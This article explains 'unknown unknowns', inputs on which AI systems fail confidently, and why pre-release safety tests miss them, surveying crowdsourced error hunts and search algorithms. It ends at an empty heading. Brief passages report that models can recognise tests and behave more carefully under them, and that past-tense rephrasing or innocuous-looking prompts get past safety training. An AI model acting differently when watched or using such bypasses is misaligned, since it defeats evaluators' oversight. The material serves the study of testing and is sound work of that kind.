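# Unknown unknowns in AI safety testing: confident failures on inputs the tests never sampled

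## What unknown unknowns are, and how a test set misses them

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is an input on which an AI system is confident and wrong, so nothing in its output warns of the error. A known unknown is an input on which the system also errs but shows low confidence, so the people running it can anticipate the mistake and check the answer by hand. In safety testing before release, testers feed the system a collection of inputs, the test set, and a grader (a person or another model) labels each response as a failure or not. A low failure rate then counts as evidence that the system is fit for the public. But a test set is finite, and the inputs that users send to the deployed system, its traffic, can include kinds that the test set lacks. A system can therefore pass its tests and still fail on those inputs with no sign of doubt.

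The machine-learning use of the term comes from a 2011 experiment in which researchers paid people to find a classifier's mistakes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses it more loosely, for any type of failure that testing has not yet found, whatever the system's confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies it to risks that nobody is yet considering. The machine-learning sense is narrower and easier to check, since a tester can observe whether the answer was wrong and whether the system showed doubt.

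### Confidence in classifiers and in language models

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories and gives each decision a score, usually between 0 and 1, called its confidence. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) explain unknown unknowns with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. Its training photographs show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two animals in those photographs, so the classifier may learn to go by colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

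An invented example shows why the score gives no warning. Suppose the classifier measures only how bright the animal is, from 0 to 1, and computes its cat score as 1/(1 + e^(−10(brightness − 0.5))). A brown cat with brightness 0.6 gets a score of 0.73. A white dog with brightness 0.95 gets 0.99, so the classifier labels it a cat with more confidence than it does the brown cat, a kind it was trained on. A grey cat with brightness 0.48 gets 0.45, so the classifier mislabels it as a dog. The grey cat is a known unknown, because its score is close enough to 0.5 that the operator knows to check the picture. The white dog is an unknown unknown, because its high score gives the operator no reason to check.

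The score in this example measures how far an input lies from the boundary between the categories. It doesn't show whether the training data included anything similar. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a related problem in neural networks. Its method finds regions where the network must give a high score even though they lie a set distance outside the convex hull of the training examples (the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all).

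How often this happens depends on the model as well as the data. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) examined models that predict which students will pass a course. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, made more low-confidence errors than confident ones. BiLSTMs, neural networks that read data as a sequence, made more confident errors than low-confidence ones. In one large online course, a 2% rate of confident errors would affect more than 300 students. The confident errors were split about evenly between students wrongly predicted to pass and students wrongly predicted to fail. When a model confidently predicts a pass for a student who is about to fail, the instructor has no reason to look again at that student.

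Lakkaraju and colleagues count an error as an unknown unknown only if the system makes it with confidence above a threshold, which the system's designer chooses. An error made with 0.75 confidence is an unknown unknown if the threshold is 0.7, but a known unknown if the threshold is 0.8.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, doesn't show users a confidence score. It computes a probability for each next word, but that number reflects the wording as much as the content, since there are many ways to phrase one answer. In practice, then, a model counts as confident if it gives a definite answer without hedging and repeats that answer when someone runs the prompt again. Suppose a person asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, which give off chlorine gas when combined. A chatbot that answers with a plain yes on ten runs out of ten has an unknown unknown. If it says yes on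 six runs and no on four, or says that it is unsure, the error is a known unknown. A tester who repeats the prompt can see that the answers vary, but an ordinary user sees only one of them. If a model ends every reply with advice to consult a professional, that advice doesn't indicate how uncertain the model is about any particular reply.

### Input regions and how testers choose their inputs

An input region is a set of inputs that share a feature people can describe, such as a dialect, the profession of the person asking, or a conversation length. White dogs are one example. The concept is useful because confident errors tend to cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume, based on earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, that errors caused by a systematic gap in the training data gather in particular parts of the input space. They also assume that the recorded features are rich enough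 to describe those parts. Otherwise, they argue, finding one unknown unknown would not help find the next, and no search could beat picking inputs at random. Both assumptions can fail, since a one-off error belongs to no region and a region nobody has described is hard to search for.

A region is empty if the test set contains no examples from it. Often the same cause leaves a gap in both the test set and the training data. If the developer of the cat-and-dog classifier sets aside a fifth of the photographs for testing, the classifier will label all of them correctly, because that fifth contains no white dogs either.

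Testers of language models commonly start from a list of risks and write prompts for each. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe doing this at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They recommend drawing up the list from existing catalogues and regulations, then having legal, product, technical and compliance staff review it to reduce blind spots. Their own list had three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice (such as legal, medical or financial) and political content. They built 1,600 basic prompts from the list, applied attack templates to these to make another 33,600, and tested two public-facing chatbots.

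The second figure is 21 times the first, but it adds only new ways of asking, so a topic missing from the 1,600 is missing from all 35,200. Goh and colleagues call the space of possible prompts almost infinite, aim only for a rough estimate of how well the chatbot withstands simple or common attacks, and warn that "a perfect score does not imply zero risk". They list conversations of several turns and prompts in several languages as future extensions.

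The alternative is to draw test prompts at random from traffic. Each kind of request then appears roughly in proportion to its share of real use, even if no one thought to test it. But random sampling tends to miss rare, dangerous requests. If one message in 100,000 asks for help with a weapon, a random sample of 5,000 will probably include none, while a tester with a list can write 200 such prompts in an afternoon. So a developer has good reason to use both methods.

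Before release, a new system has no traffic to sample at random, so developers use messages sent to earlier systems or recruit volunteers to try the new one early. Li and colleagues note that early testers may bring different tasks from the eventual public, and that what people ask for changes over time. Testers can correct for such differences by giving more weight to under-represented prompts if they know by how much, but they can't reweight kinds of input that are missing from the sample. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) suggests that unrealistic test scenarios may explain at least some of the difference between how systems perform in research and in operation.

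### The arithmetic of a missed region

If a region holds 1 in 10,000 messages and the model fails on 80% of the messages in it, a random test of 5,000 independent prompts misses the region entirely with probability (1 − 0.0001)^5000, or about 61%. Roughly 30% of such tests would include exactly one message from the region, and 9% would include two or more. The model handles one in five of the region's messages correctly, so the chance that the test includes no failure from the region is a little higher, about 67%.

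The chance of missing the region falls slowly as the sample grows. To cut it to 5%, the testers need about 30,000 prompts. A person or an automated grader then has to check all 30,000 responses, because the model gives these wrong answers confidently and checking only the doubtful ones would miss them.

A hand-written test set is certain to miss a region of inputs that none of its writers thought of. Expanding the set from 5,000 prompts to 500,000 doesn't help unless someone thinks of the region while writing the new ones.

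If the released model receives 10 million messages a day, about 1,000 of them come from the region and about 800 of those end in failure, or one every 108 seconds. These failures barely affect the average. If the model has no other faults, its overall failure rate is 0.008%, and a random test of 5,000 prompts that caught one failure would still give a pass rate of 99.98%. For people in the region, though, four in five messages go wrong. There is also no reason to expect only one such region. If there were a hundred of the same size and failure rate, the same test would miss 61 of them on average, and the model would fail 80,000 times a day.

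### Three ways a failure gets past testing

The calculation covers only failures that reach the public because the test set has no input from the region. Catching these failures requires more or different inputs, not more careful grading of the existing ones.

A failure can also go unmeasured when the test set contains inputs from the region and the system fails on them, but no test scores the behaviour. Goh and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot for refunds whose owner wants it to stay out of conversations about self-harm. A user raises the subject and the chatbot gives a kind and sensible reply. An off-the-shelf safety filter passes the reply because it checks for harmful content and has no rule about which subjects a refund chatbot should decline. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat this as one case of a wider problem, in which a score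 improves while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain. An unmeasured failure is easier to fix than an empty region, because testers can regrade the responses they already have for the behaviour they missed.

In other cases, a tester reports that the model is behaving oddly, but the people in charge release it anyway because the main scores look good. This need not be reckless, since testers raise false alarms and a single bad response in 5,000 is easy to put down to chance. There is also no settled standard. Goh and colleagues say that it is hard to give general guidelines for what is safe enough, and Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. New inputs and better grading would not have helped in such a case, because the testers already had the evidence.

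After an incident, the developer's records can show which of these happened. If the test set has no prompts from the region, the region was empty. If it does have some, the next checks are whether any grader was told to mark the behaviour as a failure, then whether anyone reported it and what response they got. Outsiders seldom have those records. Mixed cases are likely, such as a region with three test prompts, one of which produced a failure that a note calls noise.

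Models that can recognise tests do not fit neatly into this scheme. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. A model may behave more carefully when a prompt is recognisable as a test than when a member of the public makes the same request. These cases belong with the empty regions, because the test then contains no input that the model treats as ordinary use.

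### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". A United Nations panel that Bengio co-chairs called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" in its preliminary report, according to The Indian Express article *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

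Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three limitations. One is that many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not measure what they are meant to, for example because a model can use a shortcut to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Another is that benchmark results are a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the models without that training. Judging from that summary alone, the benchmarks may have lacked the kinds of conversation in which warmth does damage, or they may have included them but scored something else.

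The remaining limitation is that testing before release "cannot anticipate all future failure modes", which Bengio and colleagues attribute to the variety of uses. For example, they note that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get round a model's safety training. Past-tense requests are a good candidate for an empty region, because testers had the subject on their lists but probably not the past tense. Bengio and colleagues add that red teams, people or programs that deliberately try to make a system fail, often miss flaws when they have limited access or resources, so a clean result does not show that the risks are low.

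They cite two works for the claim, the GovTech paper and a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training should prevent) found in circulation online. Neither measures what testing misses. The jailbreak study documents attacks that members of the public were already sharing, and Goh and colleagues argue from the size of the prompt space. Their argument is sound, because a finite test cannot cover an unlimited set of inputs. But it applies equally to a system that fails 800 times a day and one that fails once a year, and a developer deciding whether to release needs to know which of the two it has. Li and colleagues propose statistical estimates of the failures still unseen to help find out.

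## Paying people to beat a classifier

The experiment that brought unknown unknowns into machine learning grew out of online advertising. Brands did not want their advertisements to appear beside racist or pornographic web pages, and nobody could inspect every page by hand. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses the example of a firm that gives each page a hate score with a classifier and keeps advertisements off pages that score high. If the classifier mistakes a hate page for a benign one, the advertisement runs there and the firm usually never learns of the mistake. Credit-card fraud is easier to monitor because customers who find false charges will complain.

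In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a talk about the project, Ipeirotis (2011) explained how such a classifier comes to have gaps. An earlier method paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to find example pages for the classifier to learn from. The workers had no incentive to look for anything new, so after a while they sent in pages much like the ones already collected, and the classifier stopped improving. It still did very well in tests but, like the cat-and-dog classifier, failed with high confidence on kinds of page that nobody had submitted.

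### Why the usual checks missed these errors

Having people read random pages is an inefficient way to find the hate pages a classifier misses. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at less than 0.1% of web pages, so a checker has to read more than 1,000 pages on average to find one example. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of hate pages and 95% of benign ones. (The paper prints this as a 95% error rate, but the arithmetic only works with 95% accuracy.) Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless pages, so nearly every error the checkers find is a false alarm.

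Finding that one missed page is expensive at the prices Ipeirotis gave in his talk. Student interns sorted about 200 websites an hour for $15, and Mechanical Turk workers sorted 2,500 an hour for $12. Reading 20,000 pages once would cost $1,500 with interns or $96 on Mechanical Turk. The $96 estimate is optimistic because some Mechanical Turk workers label pages carelessly, and a firm often needs several people to judge each page.

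Developers try to save money by choosing which pages to check. The usual method is active learning, in which people label the cases the classifier is least certain about. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, since most people would expect errors in those cases, but it finds only known unknowns. A hate page that scores 0.01 will rarely or never reach a checker, because the classifier is confident that the page is harmless.

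### How the game changed

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk to find web pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misjudged. Trusted judges, recruited separately, decided what each page really contained. Their verdicts took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

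The team then had the classifier score each address immediately. Players who thought the result was wrong submitted the page for a provisional bonus, which became permanent once the judges agreed. But players soon found that harmless pages the classifier flagged were much easier to find than hateful pages it passed. The firm could already find false alarms by reading through the flagged pages, so it didn't need to pay players for them. Some players also cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

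To deal with both problems, the team split the game into two tasks. Players looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed in one task, and only for harmless pages that it flagged in the other. If someone on the first task submitted a page that the classifier had clearly identified as hate speech, the system could reject it without sending it to a judge.

A near miss had still earned as much as a serious error, so in the final design the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error with close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. Players also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier labeled correctly but with little confidence, such as a hate page that it rated 60% likely to be one. This scale paid the most for unknown unknowns, and nobody had to choose a threshold for what counted as confident.

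### What the players found

The team ran the game against a hate speech classifier and an adult content classifier. For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample. The team divided the range of scores into bands of equal width and drew the same number of pages at random from each. With ten bands and 1,000 pages, for example, each band supplies 100 pages, even though the great majority of web pages score near zero. Stratified sampling finds more errors than random sampling because it includes many more pages the classifier is unsure about.

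The interns found errors in 9% of the pages they checked for hate speech and 16% of those they checked for adult content. The players found errors with 27% of their submissions for hate speech and more than 25% of those for adult content. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Attenberg and colleagues point out, a firm could raise the interns' rate by giving them more pages the classifier was unsure about, though the interns would then find fewer unknown unknowns.

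The kinds of error each method found matter more. Most of the errors the interns found were close to the boundary between the categories. A quarter of the errors the players found, or roughly one in every 15 submissions, were pages that the classifier had passed as benign with 100% confidence. In the earlier illustration, where one page in 20,000 is a missed hate page, a random sample of 100 pages would include one about once in 200 attempts. The text of the short workshop paper doesn't state how many pages the percentages are based on, so it is hard to judge how much chance could have shifted them.

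### Regions or oddities

The players might have found only unrelated oddities, in which case correcting each page would have protected the firm against that page alone. To check, the team trained a new classifier on the players' finds to separate the offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from the harmless pages it had flagged. They scored it by cross-validation, which means training on part of a collection and testing on the rest, then repeating with a different part held out each time. If the pages had nothing in common, the new classifier would do little better than guessing.

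The classifier trained on the players' errors did well, and Attenberg and colleagues concluded that the original classifier failed systematically on whole areas of the web. A classifier trained on the interns' pages did worse, as one would expect if those pages were ambiguous to begin with. Each classifier was also little use on the other group's errors, so the two methods had found different kinds of page.

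The players' pages might resemble each other for another reason. Ipeirotis reported that once people found a hole in the classifier they kept probing it, giving pornography in several languages as an example. Cross-validation is easy when a hundred pages come from one hole. The classifier does fail on those pages, but the test can't show how many other holes exist. Ipeirotis responded by setting three levels of reward. Players would earn most for a confident error the team did not expect, less for a confident error of a kind it already knew about, and least for a page on which the classifier was already uncertain.

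Ipeirotis said that the team could not add the errors people found to the existing classifier without making it perform worse. Attenberg and colleagues left open whether such errors can be used to improve a model. They noted that training heavily on a model's worst mistakes can ruin it, although some techniques benefit from giving extra weight to the cases a model gets wrong. The firm did learn where its classifier was likely to be wrong, so it could, for instance, have sent all pages in certain languages to a human reviewer.

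Later researchers built algorithms that search for confident errors, using the finding that these errors cluster. Some combined the algorithms with paid workers. For example, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes showing workers a rule that approximates how a model makes its confident predictions and challenging them to contradict the rule.

### Why the hit rate is not a failure rate

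The 27% figure covers only pages that people chose because they expected the classifier to fail on them, so it is not the classifier's failure rate on the web as a whole or on hate pages in general. Ipeirotis put the error rate on the pages players chose at 10 to 100 times the ordinary rate.

The hit rate doesn't show which of two classifiers is safer either. Suppose one has a single gap that every player thinks of, and the other has fifty gaps that no player thinks of and lets through more hate pages. The first would still have the higher hit rate. To learn how much a gap matters, the firm needs to know how many pages fall into it. Ipeirotis planned to measure how common each newly found error was on the web by using the page as a search query, and to pay more for common errors.

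Players also had to think of a kind of page and then find a real example of it. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners as real but rare kinds of hate speech, and few people would think to search for either. Someone who reads only English is unlikely to find hate speech in Tagalog. A firm can partly solve this problem by hiring people who know the field. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science about the longer version of the paper, Ipeirotis described a system for detecting misconduct at financial institutions. His team asked independent financial analysts to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had caught yet or might anticipate.

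### CATS4ML

In February 2021, Google researchers Aroyo and Paritosh announced a public contest on the same principle in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. CATS4ML, short for Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning, named a winner but offered no money, as Android Police noted. Participants searched Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million photographs in which machines had assigned most of the labels, for ordinary, undoctored photographs that models would confidently mislabel. An entry scored if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave the label.

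The organisers limited the contest to a short list of labels, including "bird", "muffin", "nurse" and "funeral". The announcement gives 24 labels, while *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which reports the results, lists 23. Only ten people entered, but they submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs. The organisers removed invalid and duplicate entries, leaving 10,668.

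People often disagreed about the right answer in CATS4ML, although Attenberg and colleagues had assumed, for simplicity, that nobody would dispute it once it was known. For each pair of image and label, 19 raters in the United States, India and Canada said whether the label fitted the image, and 14 others later reviewed most of the pairs. Parrish and colleagues treated an answer as clear if at least 66% of raters gave it, and 4,104 pairs (38.5%) had no clear answer. Raters disagreed, for example, about whether "bird" applied to a painting of a bird, a sports mascot or a whole roast chicken. For one pair, 92% of the American raters accepted the label, while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure.

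The wording of the question also affected the verdicts. Some raters judged whether the label was in the image, and others judged whether a machine's answer was correct. The two groups reached different verdicts on 35.8% of the pairs they both saw, mostly because one group's verdict was ambiguous and the other's wasn't. If people can't agree on the right answer, nobody can show that a model is wrong, so more than a third of the entries don't qualify as unknown unknowns.

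That left 6,564 clear pairs, which the researchers tried on six image classifiers. For 72.8% of the pairs, at least one classifier was wrong, and for 710, all six were. Raters most often attributed the errors on those 710 to visual similarity, as when a classifier mistakes a bat for a bird. But these counts don't measure the classifiers' confidence, and a pair that only one got wrong may have been a near miss. The 710 are better candidates for confident failures, although all six classifiers were variants of a single design and so were likely to share mistakes.

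The entries were also unevenly distributed. "Bird" accounted for 2,781 pairs, or 26% of the total, and "nurse" for only 45. Parrish and colleagues suggest this was because Open Images contains many bird images, which are easy to browse, and because participants knew the many ways a bird can appear. The players of *Beat the Machine* had likewise concentrated on areas where errors were easy to find.

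### Adversarial Nibbler

A larger group that included Aroyo then applied the idea to models that generate images from written prompts. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), the group's proposal, cites CATS4ML as an inspiration. It argues that when companies employ a limited number of crowdworkers and experts for red teaming, they leave out many points of view, and that an open contest would include more of them.

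These generators return a picture without a confidence score, so the organisers had to define a failure without warning differently. They asked for prompts that look harmless but produce a harmful picture, for example by naming a red liquid that resembles blood. *DataPerf* (2022), which describes a set of contests including this one, calls the resulting blind spots unknown unknowns. The term is looser here, because the lack of warning comes from the prompt rather than from a high confidence score. Such prompts are the hardest to catch with a filter that checks only text, and they can also harm users who did not intend to produce a harmful picture.

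Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) reported on the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models, DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without being told which model had made which. If a picture was harmful, the participant submitted it and described the harm. Five professional raters then judged each entry, and the participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The organisers multiplied this total by a creativity score, which rose with the variety of the participant's prompts and of the failures they caused. This gave participants a reason to look for new kinds of failure after finding one. The rewards were a place on a public leaderboard and the chance to publish at a workshop, whereas later bounties for language models pay cash.

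Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted 1,518 pairs of prompt and picture between them. One person tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied about 37% of the pairs, while the median participant tried seven prompts. Quaye and colleagues limited that person's entries in their analysis because the results would otherwise have reflected one individual's ideas of what might go wrong.

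Many entries did not meet the contest's definition. A majority of raters judged the prompt safe in only about half the pairs. Combining the published percentages gives about 470 pairs, or 31%, in which a majority found the prompt safe but did not find the picture safe. As with *Beat the Machine*, that share does not measure how often the five models produce harmful pictures for ordinary users. Quaye and colleagues chose not to compare the models, and they recommend combining the contest's prompts with others drawn from real use.

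The raters and participants agreed much more closely about some harms than others. Participants marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters agreed on 769. Participants marked 407 pictures for stereotypes and bias, but at least three raters agreed on only 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and say that their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Some of the 407 may have been false alarms. Others may have been harms that the participants recognised and the raters did not. In those cases, the contest found the right inputs but its scoring missed the failures.

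The participants also did not represent everyone who might be harmed. Quaye and colleagues estimate from website visits that 57.5% came from North America and a negligible share from Africa. The organisers responded with a second round for communities in Sub-Saharan Africa, described in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024). This addresses only part of the problem, because the organisers do not have trained raters in every region to confirm what participants find.

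## Searching unlabelled data for confident errors

The players of *Beat the Machine* chose the inputs themselves, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues used a program to choose them. The program picks inputs one at a time from an unlabelled pool and asks a person, called the oracle, for the right answer to each. It needs only the classifier's label and confidence score for each input, so someone who buys a classifier, or whose case depends on one, could test it without seeing its code or training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to assess the risk posed by defendants.

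### Dividing the pool

The system's designer first chooses a confidence threshold and a critical class, which is the class that does the most harm when assigned wrongly. For the advertising firm, the critical class would be "harmless page". The pool consists of every input that the classifier puts in that class with confidence above the threshold (0.65 in the experiments). Any error in the pool is by definition an unknown unknown.

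The program next divides the pool into groups, or partitions, each with a readable description such as "contains 'best' and does not contain 'boring'". A standard algorithm that finds common combinations of features supplies the candidate descriptions. Each candidate q gets a cost:

g(q) = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

g₁ measures how far the inputs that fit the description lie from their own average, and g₂ how far they lie from the averages of the other candidates. The terms g₃ and g₄ do the same for confidence scores, g₅ is the number of conditions in the description, and the λs are weights. By this measure, the best descriptions are short and pick out inputs that resemble each other and differ from the rest. Confidence scores matter because the classifier probably used the same logic on two inputs with similar features and similar confidence, so if one is an error the other may be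 too.

The program looks for the set of descriptions with the lowest total weight that covers the whole pool. Finding the best set is intractable for large pools, so the program repeatedly takes the description that covers the most uncovered inputs per unit of weight. The total weight of the resulting set is at most about ln N times the minimum, where N is the number of inputs. If an input fits several descriptions, it goes to the group with the nearest average.

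### Choosing where to look next

The number of errors in each group is unknown, so the program has to balance searching new groups against returning to those where it has already found errors. Mathematicians call rules for solving this kind of problem bandit algorithms, because a gambler faces a similar choice with a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts are unknown.

Each check scores 1 if it finds an error and 0 if it doesn't, minus γ times the cost of asking the oracle. The aim is to maximize the total score over a fixed number of checks. In the image experiment, γ was 0.2 and every check had a cost of 1, so a check that found an error scored 0.8 and one that didn't scored −0.2. For text, the cost rose with passage length.

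The program checks one input from each group, then always picks the next input from the group whose average reward so far plus a bonus is highest. The bonus is √(2 ln N / Nᵢ), where N is now the total number of checks so far and Nᵢ is the number in that group. A group's bonus grows while the group goes unchecked, so the program eventually returns to it.

Ordinary bandit rules assume that each machine's odds stay the same, but here the odds change because the program never checks an input twice and a group can run out of errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give old results less weight, both in the average and in the counts. The weight is the number of inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left just after the old check. If a group had nine inputs left then and has five now, the old result counts for 5/9. They call the full rule Bandit for Unknown Unknowns, or UUB.

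### An example with three partitions

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier, trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats, confidently labels 100 photographs as cats. Of these, 23 actually show dogs, but the program isn't given this information. It can make 20 checks, and the example ignores their cost to keep the arithmetic simple. The invented figures below show one possible state after ten checks.

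| Partition | Photographs | Dogs (hidden) | Checked | Dogs found | Weighted average | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, floppy ears | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.88 |
| White, pointed ears | 60 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Brown | 30 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.22 | 1.54 |

The program next checks the white animals with floppy ears, and it keeps choosing that group until it has checked all ten photographs and found all eight dogs. It spends four of the last five checks on the brown group and one on the white animals with pointed ears, whose bonus has grown. If two of those four brown photographs show dogs, the program ends with 11 errors from 20 checks. Twenty photographs drawn at random would contain 4.6 errors on average.

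The program has still missed twelve dogs. Nine are brown, and its owner at least knows that brown animals are a problem. The other three are in a group with 57 white cats, where three checks have found no errors.

### Results on biased training data

Lakkaraju and colleagues created classifiers with known kinds of gaps by leaving examples out of the training data. They removed random subgroups of negative examples from 10,000 sentences about films and from another 10,000 sentences labelled as subjective or objective. For a set of 25,000 cat and dog pictures, they trained only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. In a more natural test, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews of electronics and searched for its errors on reviews of books. The search program could check 20% of each pool.

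The method depends on errors being concentrated in a few groups. Measured by entropy, errors were 32–37% less evenly spread across the program's groups than across random groups of the same sizes. They were also more concentrated in the program's groups than in those produced by k-means, a common clustering method.

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the bandit's regret, the reward a strategy loses compared with one that always picks the best group. UUB had the lowest regret on three of the four datasets. On the Amazon reviews, an older rule that discounts results by age did slightly better, but someone has to choose its discount rate, and its results are sensitive to that choice. The full method also beat random checking, checking the classifier's least confident decisions, and checking the inputs least like the training data, even though the baselines of this last kind had access to the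 training data and UUB did not.

The program's choice of pictures matched the planted gap. It returned often to a group of white chihuahuas until it ran out of them, and to a group of brown dogs, but seldom to white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. An operator could use the descriptions of bad groups to switch the classifier off for inputs that fit them. However, the test was easier than real use would be, because removing whole subgroups from the training data creates just the clustered errors that the method assumes.

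### Counting errors or covering the pool

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that rewarding a search for each error it finds values a near-duplicate as much as the discovery of a new blind spot. Finding eight misclassified white dogs with floppy ears, for example, teaches a model's owner little more than finding two. The reward also ignores how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, and it values an error on an outlier as much as one in a region with many inputs. A bandit algorithm makes the repetition worse, because its best policy after exploring is to keep sampling from the group with the most errors.

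A coverage score replaces the count. Each input in the pool gets a value equal to its similarity to the closest error found so far, multiplied by the classifier's confidence on that input. The score is the sum of these values. Similarity is e^(−d/σ), where d is the distance between two inputs and σ controls how slowly similarity falls with distance.

In the example above, suppose similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.1 between groups, and ignore confidence. The first floppy-eared white dog scores 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1 = 18, and a second one adds almost nothing. The first brown dog then raises the similarity for 30 photographs from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 24.

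Under this score, a new error never adds more to a collection of errors than it would have added to a smaller part of that collection. This property, called submodularity, justifies a greedy search, which at each step picks the input that raises the score most. If the program knew where all the errors were, a greedy search would be guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

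A real search has to estimate the chance that each input is an error. It multiplies the input's possible gain by that chance, and revises the estimate after every check. The new estimate for a cluster is (λ × starting guess + errors found) / (λ + checks made). With a starting guess of 0.2, a λ of 5 and three errors in five checks, the estimate rises to 0.4. The guarantee no longer holds, since any check may find no error.

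Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets, because the originals were not public, and compared the methods by coverage. Their greedy search scored 24% to 46% higher than UUB. On average, it reached 61% of what a greedy search with full knowledge of the errors would score, ranging from 48% on the cat and dog pictures to 74% on the Amazon reviews. UUB did worse than checking the least confident decisions.

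That comparison favours the greedy search, since UUB was not designed to maximise coverage. The errors each method found are better evidence. On the image data, the first five errors an ideal bandit policy found were mostly pictures of tabby cats near a cage, while the greedy search found a varied set.

The coverage score counts every input near a find as explained, even those that the classifier gets right. Finding one dog among the white animals with pointed ears would add 48 points, nearly all for cats that the classifier had labelled correctly. The score also measures how widely the finds are spread within the pool, so a high score doesn't indicate that the pool resembles real use.

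### Bringing people back into the search

The oracle in these methods only answers questions. In the rule-contradicting task from *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), mentioned earlier, people also write new inputs. A rule describing the classifier might be "if a review contains 'best' and not 'bad', it is positive". A Mechanical Turk worker sees a review that meets the rule's condition and reports an error if the classifier has it wrong. If the classifier has it right, the worker tries to rewrite the review so that it becomes negative but still meets the condition, as in "The best part was when it ended".

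A bandit again decides which rule to show next. The method earned 67.5% more total reward than UUB on film reviews, 32.1% more on food reviews and 68.5% more on text messages. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well, so the gain did not come from the bandit. Showing workers a rule greatly improved results on food reviews and text messages compared with showing none, but not on film reviews, where the rules described the classifier poorly.

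Photographs are harder to rewrite than sentences, so in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini compared how people and a model group the same pictures. They trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on pictures that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. For each picture the classifier labelled confidently, the program listed the 100 pictures most similar to it according to the model and the 100 most similar according to captions that people had written. If the lists differed, the model was probably missing something that people could see. The program added the 100 most suspicious pictures to the training data with labels taken from the captions, retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

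Accuracy rose from 46% to 82% in ten rounds, or to 83% in five if the program knew which classes were missing. After the first few rounds, the classifier was also much less confident when it mislabelled the missing classes, which turned many unknown unknowns into known unknowns that an operator could catch. Ipeirotis had found that adding players' errors to his classifier made it worse. The results may differ because this classifier lacked three whole classes, which is a simple gap to fill. The method takes a lot of human effort. Choosing 100 pictures in each round required captions from five people for 1,000 pictures, although the experiment used existing captions.

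Han and colleagues also ran both earlier methods on their pictures. Their own search found more unknown unknowns, but retraining on the coverage method's choices improved the classifier more until the program had selected about 500 pictures. This supports Bansal and Weld's argument for variety when the number of checks is small. Han and colleagues also note that a search by partition can miss errors scattered thinly across many groups.

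Other hybrid methods ask people to explain errors. In *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), workers name the objects that should identify a scene and the objects the model relied on. If the model calls a kitchen a conference room, it may have relied on the chair and ceiling and ignored the oven. The program then flags other confident decisions in the same partition. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report 31% better detection than earlier methods.

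### The same idea for language models

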